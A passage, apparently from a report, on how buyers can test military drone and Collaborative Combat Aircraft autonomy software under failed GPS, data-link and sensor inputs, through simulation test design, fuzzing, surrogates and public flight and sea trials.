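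Even there, the architecture can prescribe fairly little. It can fix the modes, the permitted behaviours and the meaning of each time limit, and leave the numbers to a government-controlled data file. Changing a 60-second hold to 30 seconds would then require new tests and a briefing for crews, but no new interface. Vendors could still compete, for example on how rarely their software enters a mode by mistake.

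## Choosing test cases and running them in simulation

A buyer who must retest after every change to that data file or the software needs a set of cases small enough to repeat often, and will have to run most of them in simulation.

### A matrix of 2,160 cases

Suppose a buyer wants to compare three mission products on three airframes under these conditions:

| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
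| Mission product | A, B, C | 3 |
| Airframe | X, Y, Z | 3 |
| GPS | Good, absent, poor, false | 4 |
| Data link | Good, delayed, collapsed bandwidth, lost | 4 |
| Sensors | All working, or one altimeter silent, frozen, biased or delayed | 5 |
| Mission phase | Flying out, patrolling, flying home | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 2,160 combinations. If each run lasts 40 minutes, one computer working in real time needs 60 days to run every combination once. Testing each combination in five wind conditions would raise the total to 10,800 runs. Simulation software can often run faster than real time and on many computers at once, so it may be practical to run every combination in simulation. Real flight computers run only in real time, and a buyer may have just one set for each airframe.

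A covering array is a smaller set of cases in which every combination of any two settings appears at least once. Three inputs that each either work or fail have eight combinations, but four cases cover every pair:

| Case | GPS | Data link | Altimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Good | Working |
| 2 | Good | Lost | Frozen |
| 3 | Absent | Good | Frozen |
| 4 | Absent | Lost | Working |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their settings. If a bug occurs only when the link is lost and the altimeter is frozen, case 2 will trigger it, as long as the state of GPS makes no difference.

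The full matrix contains 200 pairs of settings. Covering them all takes at least 20 cases, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of sensor state and GPS state, and each case can include only one. Twenty cases are also enough for this matrix. Covering every combination of three settings takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 cases, and software-generated arrays are often somewhat larger than the minimum.

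Building the array from the other five factors and running every case on all three mission products gives a fairer comparison than including the product as a sixth factor. If the product were a factor, each one would be tested on about seven of the 20 cases, and not the same seven, so a poor result might only mean that its cases were harder. Running every case on all three products takes at least 60 runs for pairs and 240 for triples.

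### What the array misses

The four-case example never makes all three inputs fail together, and it never tests a lost link alone. One failure can also hide the effect of another. In case 4, an aircraft that flies home as soon as its link drops may land before its position error gets large enough to matter, so the tester learns nothing about its rule for leaving without GPS. Testing each failure alone in each mission phase fixes this. The matrix has ten failed settings, so these tests add 30 cases for each pairing of product and airframe.

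Omitting the order and timing of failures leaves a bigger gap. A case with GPS absent, the link lost and an altimeter frozen doesn't specify which failed first, and three failures can occur in six orders. If the tester also tries 1 second, 10 seconds and 5 minutes for each of the two intervals between failures, that one case becomes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54.

Timing alone can decide whether a command works. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue drone system developed at the University of Notre Dame. In simulation, they sent a pilot's command to take control during take-off, with 20 runs for each range of delays. The command failed every time if it came within the first second, in 65 per cent of runs between one and five seconds, and never between five and ten. The drone switched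 flight modes during take-off, and the command worked only after the switch. A tester who tried a single delay could have concluded that the command always worked or that it never did.

*Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. When the inertial sensors failed at the end of a simulated landing, the software began to fly home using GPS. That is safe at normal heights, but GPS height was too imprecise for flying less than 2 metres above the ground, and the drone crashed.

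Testers cannot simulate a failure at every possible moment, since Taylor and colleagues calculate that a drone with seven sensors, read a thousand times a second, has more than 100,000 possible failures each second. They focus on changes of flight mode, because a failure in the middle of a mode usually has the same effect whenever it occurs. For a contract with a 60-second hold, the same reasoning suggests restoring the link at 59 and 61 seconds as well as at 30.

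Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim built the test system for CODE, a US programme on drones that cooperate without reliable communications or GPS. In *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (2017), they raise a more basic objection to statistical test design, arguing that the parts of autonomy software depend on each other too much for a tester to isolate independent factors, and that an adversary who has watched the software can respond in ways that no statistical method would generate. This is a good reason to go beyond a covering array, though an array is still an efficient way to find failures that need only two or three conditions.

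### Levels of simulation

| Level | What is real | Where a fault can enter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | Part of the mission software | That part's inputs | Flight autonomy, most of the aircraft's motion, real timing |
| Software-in-the-loop | Nearly all the software | Simulated sensors and radios, or messages between programs | The aircraft's computers and wiring |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the flight computers | The artificial signals that reach those computers | Vibration, weather, real radio conditions |

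*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes a simplified model of a drone that runs PX4, another open-source autopilot. The model keeps the real obstacle-avoidance planner but replaces the aircraft's dynamics with simple limits, such as a top speed of 3 metres per second. It runs about ten times as fast as the full simulator, so it is useful for choosing cases to run again at a higher level.

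For software-in-the-loop simulation, Taylor and colleagues changed only the drivers that read the sensors and command the motors, so the simulation tested the same failure-handling code that would run in flight.

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recommend using hardware-in-the-loop simulation to measure delays and test recovery from hardware faults before flying the aircraft, first in an enclosed space and then in the open. This simulation can reveal that a planner finishes in time on a desktop but not on the aircraft's slower computer. According to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), PX4 works with both software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop simulators. If the same mission goes differently in the two, the likely cause is the computers or their connections.

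### Injecting a fault

A tester can simulate GPS loss on a CCA in at least two places. The more realistic place is the simulated receiver. When it stops supplying positions, flight autonomy continues on inertial navigation and sends mission autonomy a position with growing uncertainty. The easier place is the messages from flight autonomy to mission autonomy. There, the tester has to imitate the drift and growing uncertainty. Deleting the messages would create a different failure, because flight autonomy would normally keep sending an inertial position.

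Changing the messages means every mission product can receive the same drift, whatever the aircraft maker's navigation filter would have done. A buyer could compare products this way and then repeat some cases at the receiver to test the whole aircraft.

CODE changed the messages, and Scheidt and colleagues found they also had to change the replies. For safety, the autopilot kept its true GPS position while the mission software received a false one. Suppose the false position is 300 metres east of the true one. In a real navigation failure, an aircraft heading for a waypoint would end up 300 metres west of it. An autopilot using the true position would instead reach the waypoint, and the mission software would then receive a position 300 metres east of it. The test system therefore subtracted the injected error from each commanded waypoint before passing it to the autopilot.

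An injected fault can also miss the state it was meant to test. Chambers and colleagues wait until the drone reaches that state, start a timer, and then send the mode change. If the drone never reaches the state, or has left it when the change arrives, they label the run invalid. Otherwise, a run in which the fault never reached the software would be counted as a pass.

### Matched runs

To compare vendors, the tester puts each product through the same failure and looks for the moment when their behaviour differs:

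1. Load the same aircraft model, mission, maps and weather for every product, and record all the version numbers.
2. Use the same random seeds for wind, sensor noise and message loss. A seed is a starting number from which a computer generates a repeatable random sequence.
3. Start every run from the same saved state and inject the fault at the same time.
4. Record every input the product receives, its mode changes, its contingency behaviour, the delay before that behaviour starts, and the closest approach to each limit.
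5. Repeat with new seeds, because one matched set may be unusual.
6. Find the first difference in each set and work out its cause.

The seeds should fix only the simulated world and leave the product's own random numbers at their flight settings.

Wind, sensor noise and message loss each need a separate random sequence. If they share one, a product that sends an extra message uses up a number that would have set the next gust, so the products being compared fly in different winds. Tying each random number to a moment in the simulation also helps keep conditions the same for every product.

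Matching makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose wind affects two products equally, causing the time at which an aircraft turns home to vary with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Each product's own randomness adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. Between unmatched runs, the difference in turning time has a standard deviation of √(2 × (20² + 5²)), or about 29 seconds. In matched runs, the effect of the wind cancels out, leaving √(2 × 5²), or about 7 seconds.

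It is hard to inject a fault at an equivalent moment for every product. If one product flies wider turns, it starts its second leg later. A fault 600 seconds into the flight then occurs when the products are in different places, while a fault at the start of the second leg occurs when they have different amounts of fuel. Starting from a saved state about two minutes before the fault avoids most of this problem. The products have time to build their plans and track lists but little time to diverge.

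Once the products behave differently, they also receive different inputs. If product A turns home at 412 seconds and product B stays until 431, they will meet different traffic, so their later distances from other aircraft can't be compared fairly. To explain the first difference, the tester can replay A's recorded inputs to B. If B still doesn't turn at 412 seconds, the cause is in the products, which may, for example, interpret a reported uncertainty differently.

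The cause may also be a gap in the specification or a mistake in the test, and Chambers and colleagues found both. When Drone Response ignored a return command during take-off, the team decided that the specification was missing a requirement for the drone to land in that situation. Three of the 11 failures that their method reported were false alarms, because the checking rules had not allowed for PX4 reporting some hovering commands under another mode's name.

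### When there is no single right answer

If the specification allows both holding and returning, a test can't mark either one wrong, but it can still check whether the vehicle follows written safety rules. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) searches for inputs that make a vehicle break such rules, for example by opening a parachute too close to the ground. Someone has to write the rules first. Chambers and colleagues needed about six hours to draw up a decision tree that sorts runs into passed, failed and invalid, and another hour or two to correct it.

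A tester can also compare a product's behaviour in related scenarios, which is called metamorphic testing. If an aircraft stays longer without GPS when it has a worse accelerometer and correct data about the accelerometer's quality, something is probably wrong, even if nobody knows the ideal time to leave. Rotating the whole scenario by 90 degrees, including the wind and the map, should rotate the flight path by 90 degrees. These checks suit degraded behaviour because it is often easier to say which way a response should change than exactly what it should be.

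The buyer can compare results for the remaining differences. If B completes as many searches as A, lands with more fuel and keeps further from its limits, B did better, whether it held or returned. If B completes more searches but lands with less fuel, the buyer has to decide how much fuel to give up for each additional search.

Language models can read the logs, but they also need to know what to look for. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, tried this on 50 flight logs, half of which contained a confirmed flaw:

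| Method | Flawed logs found, of 25 | False alarms, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model told which flaw to look for | 19 | 3 |
| Language model without that information | 18 | 11 |
| Older detector that uses only motion data | 4 | 15 |

The model was GPT-OSS-120B, which is small by current standards, so a stronger one would probably do better. But the same model raised almost four times as many false alarms without a description of the suspected flaw.

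### Fuzzing and adaptive stress testing

A covering array spreads its cases evenly, while a search method concentrates on cases that seem likely to fail. Fuzzing runs the software on many varied inputs and checks each run for failures. Many fuzzers then make small changes to the inputs that came closest to causing a failure.

Chambers and colleagues fuzzed mode changes and failsafes (automatic responses to a fault), and varied GPS noise, wind and compass interference. They ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, and 77 runs failed. Grouping similar failures and removing three false alarms left seven faults in how Drone Response changed modes and one in PX4. The system's developers had found only one of these in 18 months of work that included hundreds of real flights. In one fault, noisy GPS made the drone switch repeatedly between its take-off and landing modes.

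Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Researchers developed it to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for crewed aircraft. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances, such as which messages get lost, and runs the scenario thousands of times. It receives a reward when the aircraft breaks a limit and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance.

Suppose two drones can come too close either after 20 lost reports in a row, or after six if one drone also makes a turn that occurs one time in ten. If the link loses each message independently with a probability of one half, the long outage has a chance of about 1 in a million, and the short outage with the turn about 1 in 640. The algorithm should therefore report the short outage with the turn, which designers would probably fix first.

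The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. Lott and Honary's burst losses have the same average, but with them the long outage has a chance of about 1 in 15 and the short outage with a turn has a chance of about 1 in 34, which reverses the ranking.

### Surrogates and the drone-testing competitions

A surrogate is a fast approximation of the full simulator. The tester uses it to screen thousands of candidate cases and runs only the most promising ones in the full simulator.

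Much of the recent public evidence on these methods comes from an annual competition held at two software-testing events, the ICST conference and the SBFT workshop. Entrants write programs that place obstacles in the path of a simulated drone with a camera-based avoidance system built on PX4. According to ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, the aim is to make the drone crash or stray well off its path. The scoring counts any approach within 1.5 metres of an obstacle as a failure.

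*ICST tool competition 2025* (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025) compared three entries and a baseline on three missions, and ranked them by the number and variety of failures they found. Shrinah and Eder's generator won overall across that year's two events. It places two obstacles so that the drone must follow an S-shaped path, and tries each layout in the simplified model before running a full simulation.

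Shrinah, Bennett and Eder replaced the simplified model with a neural network in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (November 2026). They trained it on 2,716 simulations of one straight flight past two obstacles to predict how close the drone would come to them. For a new mission, their program picks one leg and rotates and shifts the map until that leg lines up with the straight flight. It generates random obstacle layouts, keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance, and swaps some for more varied ones. It then returns the map to its original position and runs the selected layouts in the full simulator.

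Of 900 simulations chosen this way, 375 (42 per cent) were failures, compared with about 10 per cent of the random training cases. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the random cases came from the straight flight and the others from three different missions. The training runs also take time, and including them brings the total to 640 failures in 3,616 simulations, or 18 per cent. Reusing the network on more missions would bring the overall rate closer to 42 per cent.

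The network's predictions were much worse on complicated routes. Its typical error was 0.5 metres on the kind of flight it had trained on and 0.71 metres on a mission that crossed the obstacle area once. The error rose to 1.35 metres with two crossings and 1.46 metres with three. Those last two errors are nearly as large as the 1.5-metre clearance below which a flight counts as a failure, so a tester can use such a network to choose test cases but shouldn't use it to decide whether the software passes them.

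Shrinah and colleagues also rescored the competition entries alongside their own method, which came first on the 2025 rules and second on the 2026 rules. These are not official placings. The 2026 rules doubled the weight of diversity to half the score and split it between varied layouts and varied flight paths. The rescored 2026 results were:

| Tool | Confirmed failures among cases evaluated | Rank for varied flight paths on the three missions | Overall value, lower is better |
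|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 2, 2, 3 | 5.50 |
| Symmetry-aware method | 58 of 60 | 3, 4, 4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 1, 1, 1 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 4, 3, 2 | 9.75 |

The symmetry-aware method produced the most varied obstacle layouts on every mission but some of the least varied flights. A tester can vary the inputs widely and still keep finding much the same failure. TLQD found far fewer failures but produced the widest range of flight paths, which may make it more useful to a buyer looking for unknown problems.

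The competitions vary obstacles, not input failures, so their results are evidence about search methods but provide little evidence about how software behaves when inputs fail. A buyer could instead train a surrogate model on the timing, order and size of faults. A high failure rate in the selected tests would not mean that the product fails often in service, because the search picks cases that are likely to fail.

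### Failsafe bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot

Vendors of combat-drone software don't publish their bugs, but anyone can inspect the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. Both can fly missions and respond to failures on their own, so their bugs are a reasonable guide to what a tester might find in other autonomy software.

Taylor and colleagues reviewed 215 bugs that developers had fixed in the two autopilots between 2016 and 2019. Bugs in handling failed sensors made up 20 per cent of the total but 40 per cent of those that caused crashes. The software often fell back on a default, such as returning home, without checking that the drone could still do it. Nearly half of the sensor bugs needed no special weather or equipment to reproduce.

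Their tool then found ten new sensor bugs. It also found all five old bugs that they had deliberately put back, while a leading statistical method found none of them. However, the tool only makes sensors stop reporting for the rest of the flight, so it doesn't test frozen, biased or delayed readings, or a sensor that recovers.

Liang and colleagues used AI agents to read the code, propose possible flaws and write a simulation test for each. The agents proposed 428 flaws. The system dropped 235 of these because a simulation without hardware such as winches and camera mounts couldn't show their effects. It reported 147 of the rest as real. Two experts rejected 40 of those and merged duplicates, which left 105 previously unknown flaws:

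| Type | Number | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled command values | 57 | The autopilot accepts an impossible boundary that the drone can never be inside |
| Departures from the message standard | 11 | PX4 reads a setting for leaving a holding pattern as a heading, which changes when the hold ends |
| Inconsistent internal state | 29 | The drone reports that it is holding but flies on to the next waypoint |
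| Missing safeguards | 8 | The drone accepts a command that takes it towards closed airspace |

Falsely reporting that the aircraft is in a hold is especially bad for predictability, because the display reinforces the operator's mistaken expectation. A test that checked only the reported mode would miss the error, so testers should compare each reported mode with the aircraft's actual movement.

Other studies have found related mistakes. In *RouthSearch* (2025), badly chosen control settings kept ArduPilot drones from stopping. The software did not handle that failure, so a drone in brake mode circled endlessly, and one returning home never began to land. *ADGFUZZ* (2026) describes route-tracking code that keeps moving its target point forward without checking where the aircraft is, so it could mark a leg as finished that the aircraft had not flown. *ConTest* (2025) reports 253 bugs in how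 the two autopilots check their inputs, 58 of them new.

Bug types can also suggest test cases. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises an earlier study that sorted 569 autopilot bugs into eight types, including wrong limits, misused formulas, mismatches between hardware and software, and faulty initialisation. A tester looking for initialisation bugs, for example, would restart a sensor in flight, a case the 2,160-case matrix doesn't include.

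### Simulator error

A product can pass in simulation because the simulated failure is easier than the real one. Many simple sensor models add an independent random error to each reading, and averaging removes most of that error. Real GPS errors change slowly, so a one-minute average could be wrong by nearly as much as a single reading, and software that relies on averaging would perform much better in simulation than in the air. Simple models also leave out causes that affect several measurements at once, such as the motor vibration that probably corrupted both position and altitude on the British display drone.

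Radio models often leave out the aircraft itself. When a drone banks at 39 degrees, as in the racetrack example, its wing or body may come between its antenna and a teammate's. Messages then tend to get lost in turns, when a teammate that assumes straight flight makes its largest errors. A simulator that drops messages at random can match the average loss but miss this link between turns and lost messages. CODE's early model was even simpler and cut off GPS for any aircraft within a set distance of a simulated interference source. Scheidt and colleagues planned to consider more physics-based calculations later.

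Flight recordings can show where a model is wrong. The tester feeds the wind and commands from a real flight into the simulator and compares its output with the recording. The comparison should include how fast the position error grows, how long data link outages last and how late messages arrive. It should cover how often extreme values occur as well as the averages. If the simulator predicts that one flight in 20 will drift more than 500 metres in five minutes without GPS, but six of 20 real flights do, its model underestimates how often large drift occurs. The tester should adjust the model with some flights and check it against others, since a model will usually match the data used to tune it.

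Comparing a simulated flight with a real one requires records of both that contain the relevant data. The *UAV Testing Competition Dataset* stores position, velocity, attitude, inertial readings, flight mode, wind and obstacles for each simulated PX4 flight. PX4 logs real flights in the same format, so a tester could compare the two directly. To check a data-link model, the tester would also need to know when each message was sent and received.

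Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six of their simulated failures on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched back and forth between landing and computer-controlled flight, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two that did not recur both involved the geofence, the drone's programmed boundary. In simulation, the drone had carried out a pilot's command late or not at all after crossing the geofence, but the real drone responded as commanded. The real geofence also behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected, so the simulator's results on boundaries were unreliable.

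The team flew only cases that had failed in simulation, so these flights could reveal false alarms but not missed failures. A tester should also fly a random sample of the cases that every product passed in simulation.

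## Flight trials under degraded conditions

A buyer can fly only a small share of the cases it simulates. Testing 30 single-failure cases on each of the twelve CCA pairings of software and airframe would take 360 runs. At four runs per sortie, that is 90 sorties, without repeating any runs or combining two failures.

Flight trials are worth their cost mainly because they reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. At the US Navy's yearly exercise in Point Mugu, California, aircraft flew more than 750 sorties this year to expose integration problems before fleet crews met them on deployment, according to Seapower Magazine's *EXERCISE Gray Flag* (2026). For mission autonomy, flight trials add real antennas that lose signal when the aircraft banks, and a pilot who may be busy with another task when the drone turns for home.

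### Space, permission and a way back

Safety margins use up much of a test range. Suppose the range is 50 kilometres square and a drone crosses it at a height of 6,000 metres and a speed of 200 metres per second. If the safety officer shuts the drone down, it falls for about 35 seconds, ignoring drag, and travels 7 kilometres forwards. The shutdown line therefore has to be 7 kilometres inside the boundary. A safety pilot should also have room to turn the drone round before that line. With bank limited to 30 degrees, the turn takes another 7 kilometres, and three seconds of reaction time add 0.6 kilometres. That leaves a square about 21 kilometres across for the test, roughly a sixth of the range's area.

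The drone would cross the square test area in under two minutes, so it has to keep turning, and the turns partly cancel its accelerometer error. It can therefore drift less during a GPS-loss test in a small area than it would on a straight flight home.

Tests that interfere with real GPS or communications signals also need permission. The US Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Federal Communications Commission each have rules on them, and organisers have to limit the effect on nearby towns and airliners, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025). Many military ranges lack the equipment for such tests, and the most advanced ranges, such as White Sands in New Mexico, are in heavy demand from larger programmes. The organisers of a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025 had started looking for a site the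 previous summer.

The crew must be able to recover the aircraft without relying on anything the test disables. The safety pilot needs a separate radio on a frequency that the trial does not disrupt. The range needs its own radar or optical tracker, because a drone that has lost its position can't report where it is. If the failure is artificial, an onboard timer should end it after a few minutes, even if every radio has failed. The crew can check all this on the first run by triggering the failure for ten seconds and having the safety pilot take control.

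To stop a run, the safety pilot should take control before anyone restores the inputs, because a sudden position correction could set off a new manoeuvre.

### Ways to degrade an input in flight

| Method | Main weakness | Same failure for every product? | Permission to disturb signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch inputs off on board | Real failures are rarely so clean | Yes | Not needed |
| Feed in recorded or simulated inputs | The errors don't depend on how this aircraft is flying | Yes | Not needed |
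| Fly in a real contested signal environment | The interference changes from run to run | No | Needed |

Engineers switch inputs off by adding a small program that blocks selected messages before they reach the mission software. Blocking messages works well for reproducing lost links and silent sensors. To reproduce GPS loss, the program has to send a drifting position instead, as in simulation.

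Recorded inputs can reproduce poor and false signals too. For GPS, testers have to replay the recorded errors rather than the recorded positions, because the positions describe the path of a different flight. If the recorded position was 40 metres east of the true one at some moment, the program shifts the drone's current GPS position 40 metres east. It can reproduce a bad data link by dropping messages in the recorded pattern. However, if the original messages were lost because a wing blocked the antenna in a turn, the program may drop messages while the new aircraft is flying level.

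Flying in a real contested environment tests the receivers and antennas as well as the software, so it is the best check on whether artificial failures were realistic. It is much worse for comparing products, because drones that take different paths receive different interference, and the people and equipment producing it may change during the day. Flying product A, then B twice, then A again cancels out a steady change in conditions, but not a sudden one. It is usually better to compare products using artificial failures introduced onboard, and to use a few flights against real interference to check that those failures are realistic.

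Engineers can collect some useful data with almost no extra risk. While the aircraft navigates by GPS, a second navigation program can run in the background without GPS, and engineers can later compare the two sets of positions. This comparison measures the second program's drift on every flight. It can't show how the mission software would have responded to the drift, because the aircraft never acted on the second program's positions.

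### The order of a trial

A trial should introduce one failure at a time, then combinations, then failures the crew doesn't expect. These invented limits are for an aircraft that has to leave its area when its position error may exceed 500 metres:

| Stage | Example | Stop the run if |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | The whole mission with good inputs | The aircraft strays 500 m from its planned path, or the safety pilot's link drops |
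| One failure | No GPS for five minutes | The drone's estimated position is more than 1 km from the tracker's |
| Combined failures | Lost link, then no GPS ten seconds later | The drone enters no degraded mode within 90 seconds, or comes within 2 km of another aircraft |
| Unexpected failures | A case from an earlier stage, at a time the crew doesn't know | The crew's response brings two aircraft within 3 km of each other |

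The safety pilot's link check and the recall line apply throughout, and each stage keeps any earlier limits that still make sense.

The limit for stopping a run has to be looser than the limit the product must meet. If the safety pilot stepped in at 500 metres, testers could never detect a drone that leaves late. Testers should also count stopped runs separately, because nobody knows what the drone would have done next.

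In the last stage, the safety pilot and range staff know which failure is coming, but the operator and the vendor's engineers don't. Some runs should contain no failure, so that the crew doesn't expect one on every flight. When the display shows a problem, the operator can say over a recorded channel what they expect the drone to do, which tests whether the operator can predict its behavior under a realistic workload. The same aircraft should already have flown with each of these failures when the crew knew it was coming.

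The U.S. Air Force followed a similar build-up for its first CCA missile shot. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes flights with an inert weapon to check handling, then simulated tests of the data link between aircraft and weapon, and finally a live missile shot. Testing in this order gave engineers fewer possible causes to consider if a step failed.

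### Trials that degraded inputs on purpose

Few public trials have put autonomous vehicles through failed inputs, and several of the best known didn't use aircraft:

| Trial | Vehicles | What degraded the inputs | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE, United States, 2018–19 | Aircraft: up to six real, with up to 24 virtual | Testers denied GPS and communications | Aircraft met mission objectives |
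| TORVICE, Australia, 2023 | Ground vehicles, **not aircraft** | Electronic, laser and navigation attacks | No performance figures |
| Alaska, United States, 2025 | Aircraft: small attack drones | Live jamming | Missed targets and crashes |
| Navy tests, California, 2025 | Boats, **not aircraft** | Software failures and human error | A collision and a capsized support boat |
| Plymouth Sound, United Kingdom, 2019 | One aircraft at a time, plus a boat and submarines, which were **not aircraft** | Unplanned radio and hardware faults | Only the aircraft carried out its mission |

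The CODE trials come closest to the testing a CCA buyer needs. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A human commander gave the aircraft their objectives, and when communications failed, the aircraft kept searching for and engaging targets, including ones that appeared without warning. The programme manager said testers had denied both communications and GPS "for extended periods".

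DARPA (2019) reports that six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft in four runs during CODE's final demonstration in February 2019. Targets, threats and countermeasures were virtual. The GPS loss was probably artificial too, since CODE's test system worked by changing the messages that reached the mission software.

DARPA reports that the aircraft met their objectives but gives no position errors, completion rates or results for the same missions with good inputs. It also doesn't report whether the commander could foresee what the team would do. That would have been useful to measure, because CODE changed what drones do when they lose communications. Previously, a drone went back to its last programmed mission. CODE aircraft could share out new tasks among themselves, which is more capable but probably harder for a commander who is out of contact to predict.

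The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, so the testers scaled the virtual threats to match. This scaling doesn't fully correct for the difference in turning radius. At the same bank angle, a drone at a tenth of the speed turns in a hundredth of the radius, 50 metres instead of 5 kilometres. Even on a map shrunk tenfold, it turns ten times more tightly than the fast aircraft, so it can recover from a decision that would come too late for the fast aircraft.

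Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon had earlier flown Tigersharks at China Lake, California, to validate CODE's open software architecture (DARPA, 2018). Both teams flew the same type of aircraft, which is a good starting point for a matched comparison, but DARPA's statement that the flights "exceeded their objectives" covers both teams together.

The next two trials used real interference. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States held TORVICE under their AUKUS defence partnership at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia in late 2023. Unarmed British and American robotic ground vehicles stood in for missile launchers and other vehicles, and Australian scientists attacked the robots' communications, optical sensors and navigation. Having one country's scientists attack the others' vehicles is sensible because a supplier may avoid testing its own product against attacks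 it expects to succeed.

The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the trial aimed to test whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected, and calls it successful. Neither its account nor U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) reports how many missions the vehicles completed. The trial is also weak evidence of how aircraft would behave, since a ground vehicle that loses its position can usually stop and wait.

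Failures in the Alaska trial are much better documented because reporters attended. The Defense Innovation Unit invited five companies to bring drones and radio prototypes to a range near Fort Wainwright. Defense News' *Jammed and confused Alaska trial shows pitfalls of fielding US drones* (2025) describes soldiers trying to disrupt the navigation and communications of two long-range attack drones, made by AV and Dragoon. On the second day, AV's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Dragoon's flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Stockman's New York Times article *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* describes a drone that missed by about 80 feet (24 metres) and another that nose-dived at launch.

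Jamming was only part of the problem, since most of the companies had never before flown their systems outside a laboratory. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, told Defense News that it was too early to diagnose the failures because jamming and software bugs can interact. The companies made baseline flights on the first day, which should help to separate the two.

Both the drones and the interference changed during the trial. The organisers wanted companies to fix problems overnight and try again. C4ISRNET reports that much of the soldiers' equipment was more than 20 years old and had less effect than the organisers had hoped, so on the second day the trial shifted from interfering with command links to interfering with satellite navigation. By the end, both attack drones had made impacts and were getting closer to their targets. Making changes between flights was a good way to develop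 a prototype, but the first and last flights may have tested different software against different interference, so comparing them can't show how much either drone improved.

The soldiers' division has since held another event with drone vendors near Fort Greely, also in Alaska. *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, 2025) describes the event as a way to experiment with technologies in Arctic conditions.

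### Failures nobody planned

The Navy's 2025 tests off California show what can happen when software from one company controls a vehicle from another, although no jamming was reported. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, obtained videos of a July test involving drone boats from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other hit it from the side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the footage as showing one boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed.

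In a test weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

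If that is right, the fault lay at the same kind of boundary that separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy on a CCA. But this explanation comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other people said the Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety, and these accounts do not establish which company's software failed.

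The accidents suggest two rules for a mixed team. When one vehicle stops responding, every other vehicle should move away or hold position before anyone starts to fix it. Nobody should approach or tow a vehicle until a physical switch has cut its propulsion. An aircraft team needs a version of the first rule that keeps every aircraft flying, such as sending each one to its own reserved height.

*An Experimental Approach to the Challenges of Mission Planning for Collaborative Maritime* (Turnock, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by the defence company Thales and the University of Southampton to plan missions for a small aircraft, a 3-metre boat and small submarines from one system. The team installed none of its own software on the vehicles, to avoid disturbing the manufacturers' safety assurance. On the second day of trials in Plymouth Sound in October 2019, the boat responded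 reliably only within about 20 metres of its support vessel. The next day its range was about 200 metres, and the team ended the sea trial early to investigate.

The submarines stayed ashore because they could not float at the angle needed to raise their antennas fully. The first aircraft landed hard, partly because upgrades had added weight, and a lighter one replaced it. On the fourth day the team sent a joint mission to all the vehicles, but only the aircraft carried it out. Receiving a mission in the right format therefore did not show that a vehicle could perform it.

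Turnock and colleagues prepared fairly well for this kind of week. They obtained permission from the Civil Aviation Authority, warned local shipping, and wrote a playbook of tests in order of increasing complexity. They included more tests than they had time to run, so they could choose each morning based on the weather and the previous day's results. They also caught a mistake in time, when detailed seabed data showed that a planned route ended in water too shallow for the trial, although ordinary charts had shown it as deep enough. They concluded that testing the complete system in the laboratory earlier might have found some of the software faults.

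None of these trials measured whether rival products respond alike to the same failure, though one planned sea test addressed a similar question. *Interoperability for Multi-Domain Robotic Vehicles* (Ball, 2021) describes a NATO research group's protocol for letting vehicles with different companies' autonomy software work together when communications are limited. SeeByte planned to demonstrate the protocol with marine vehicles at an exercise in 2022. This announcement was published before the exercise, so it contains no results.

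### CCA flights up to December 2026

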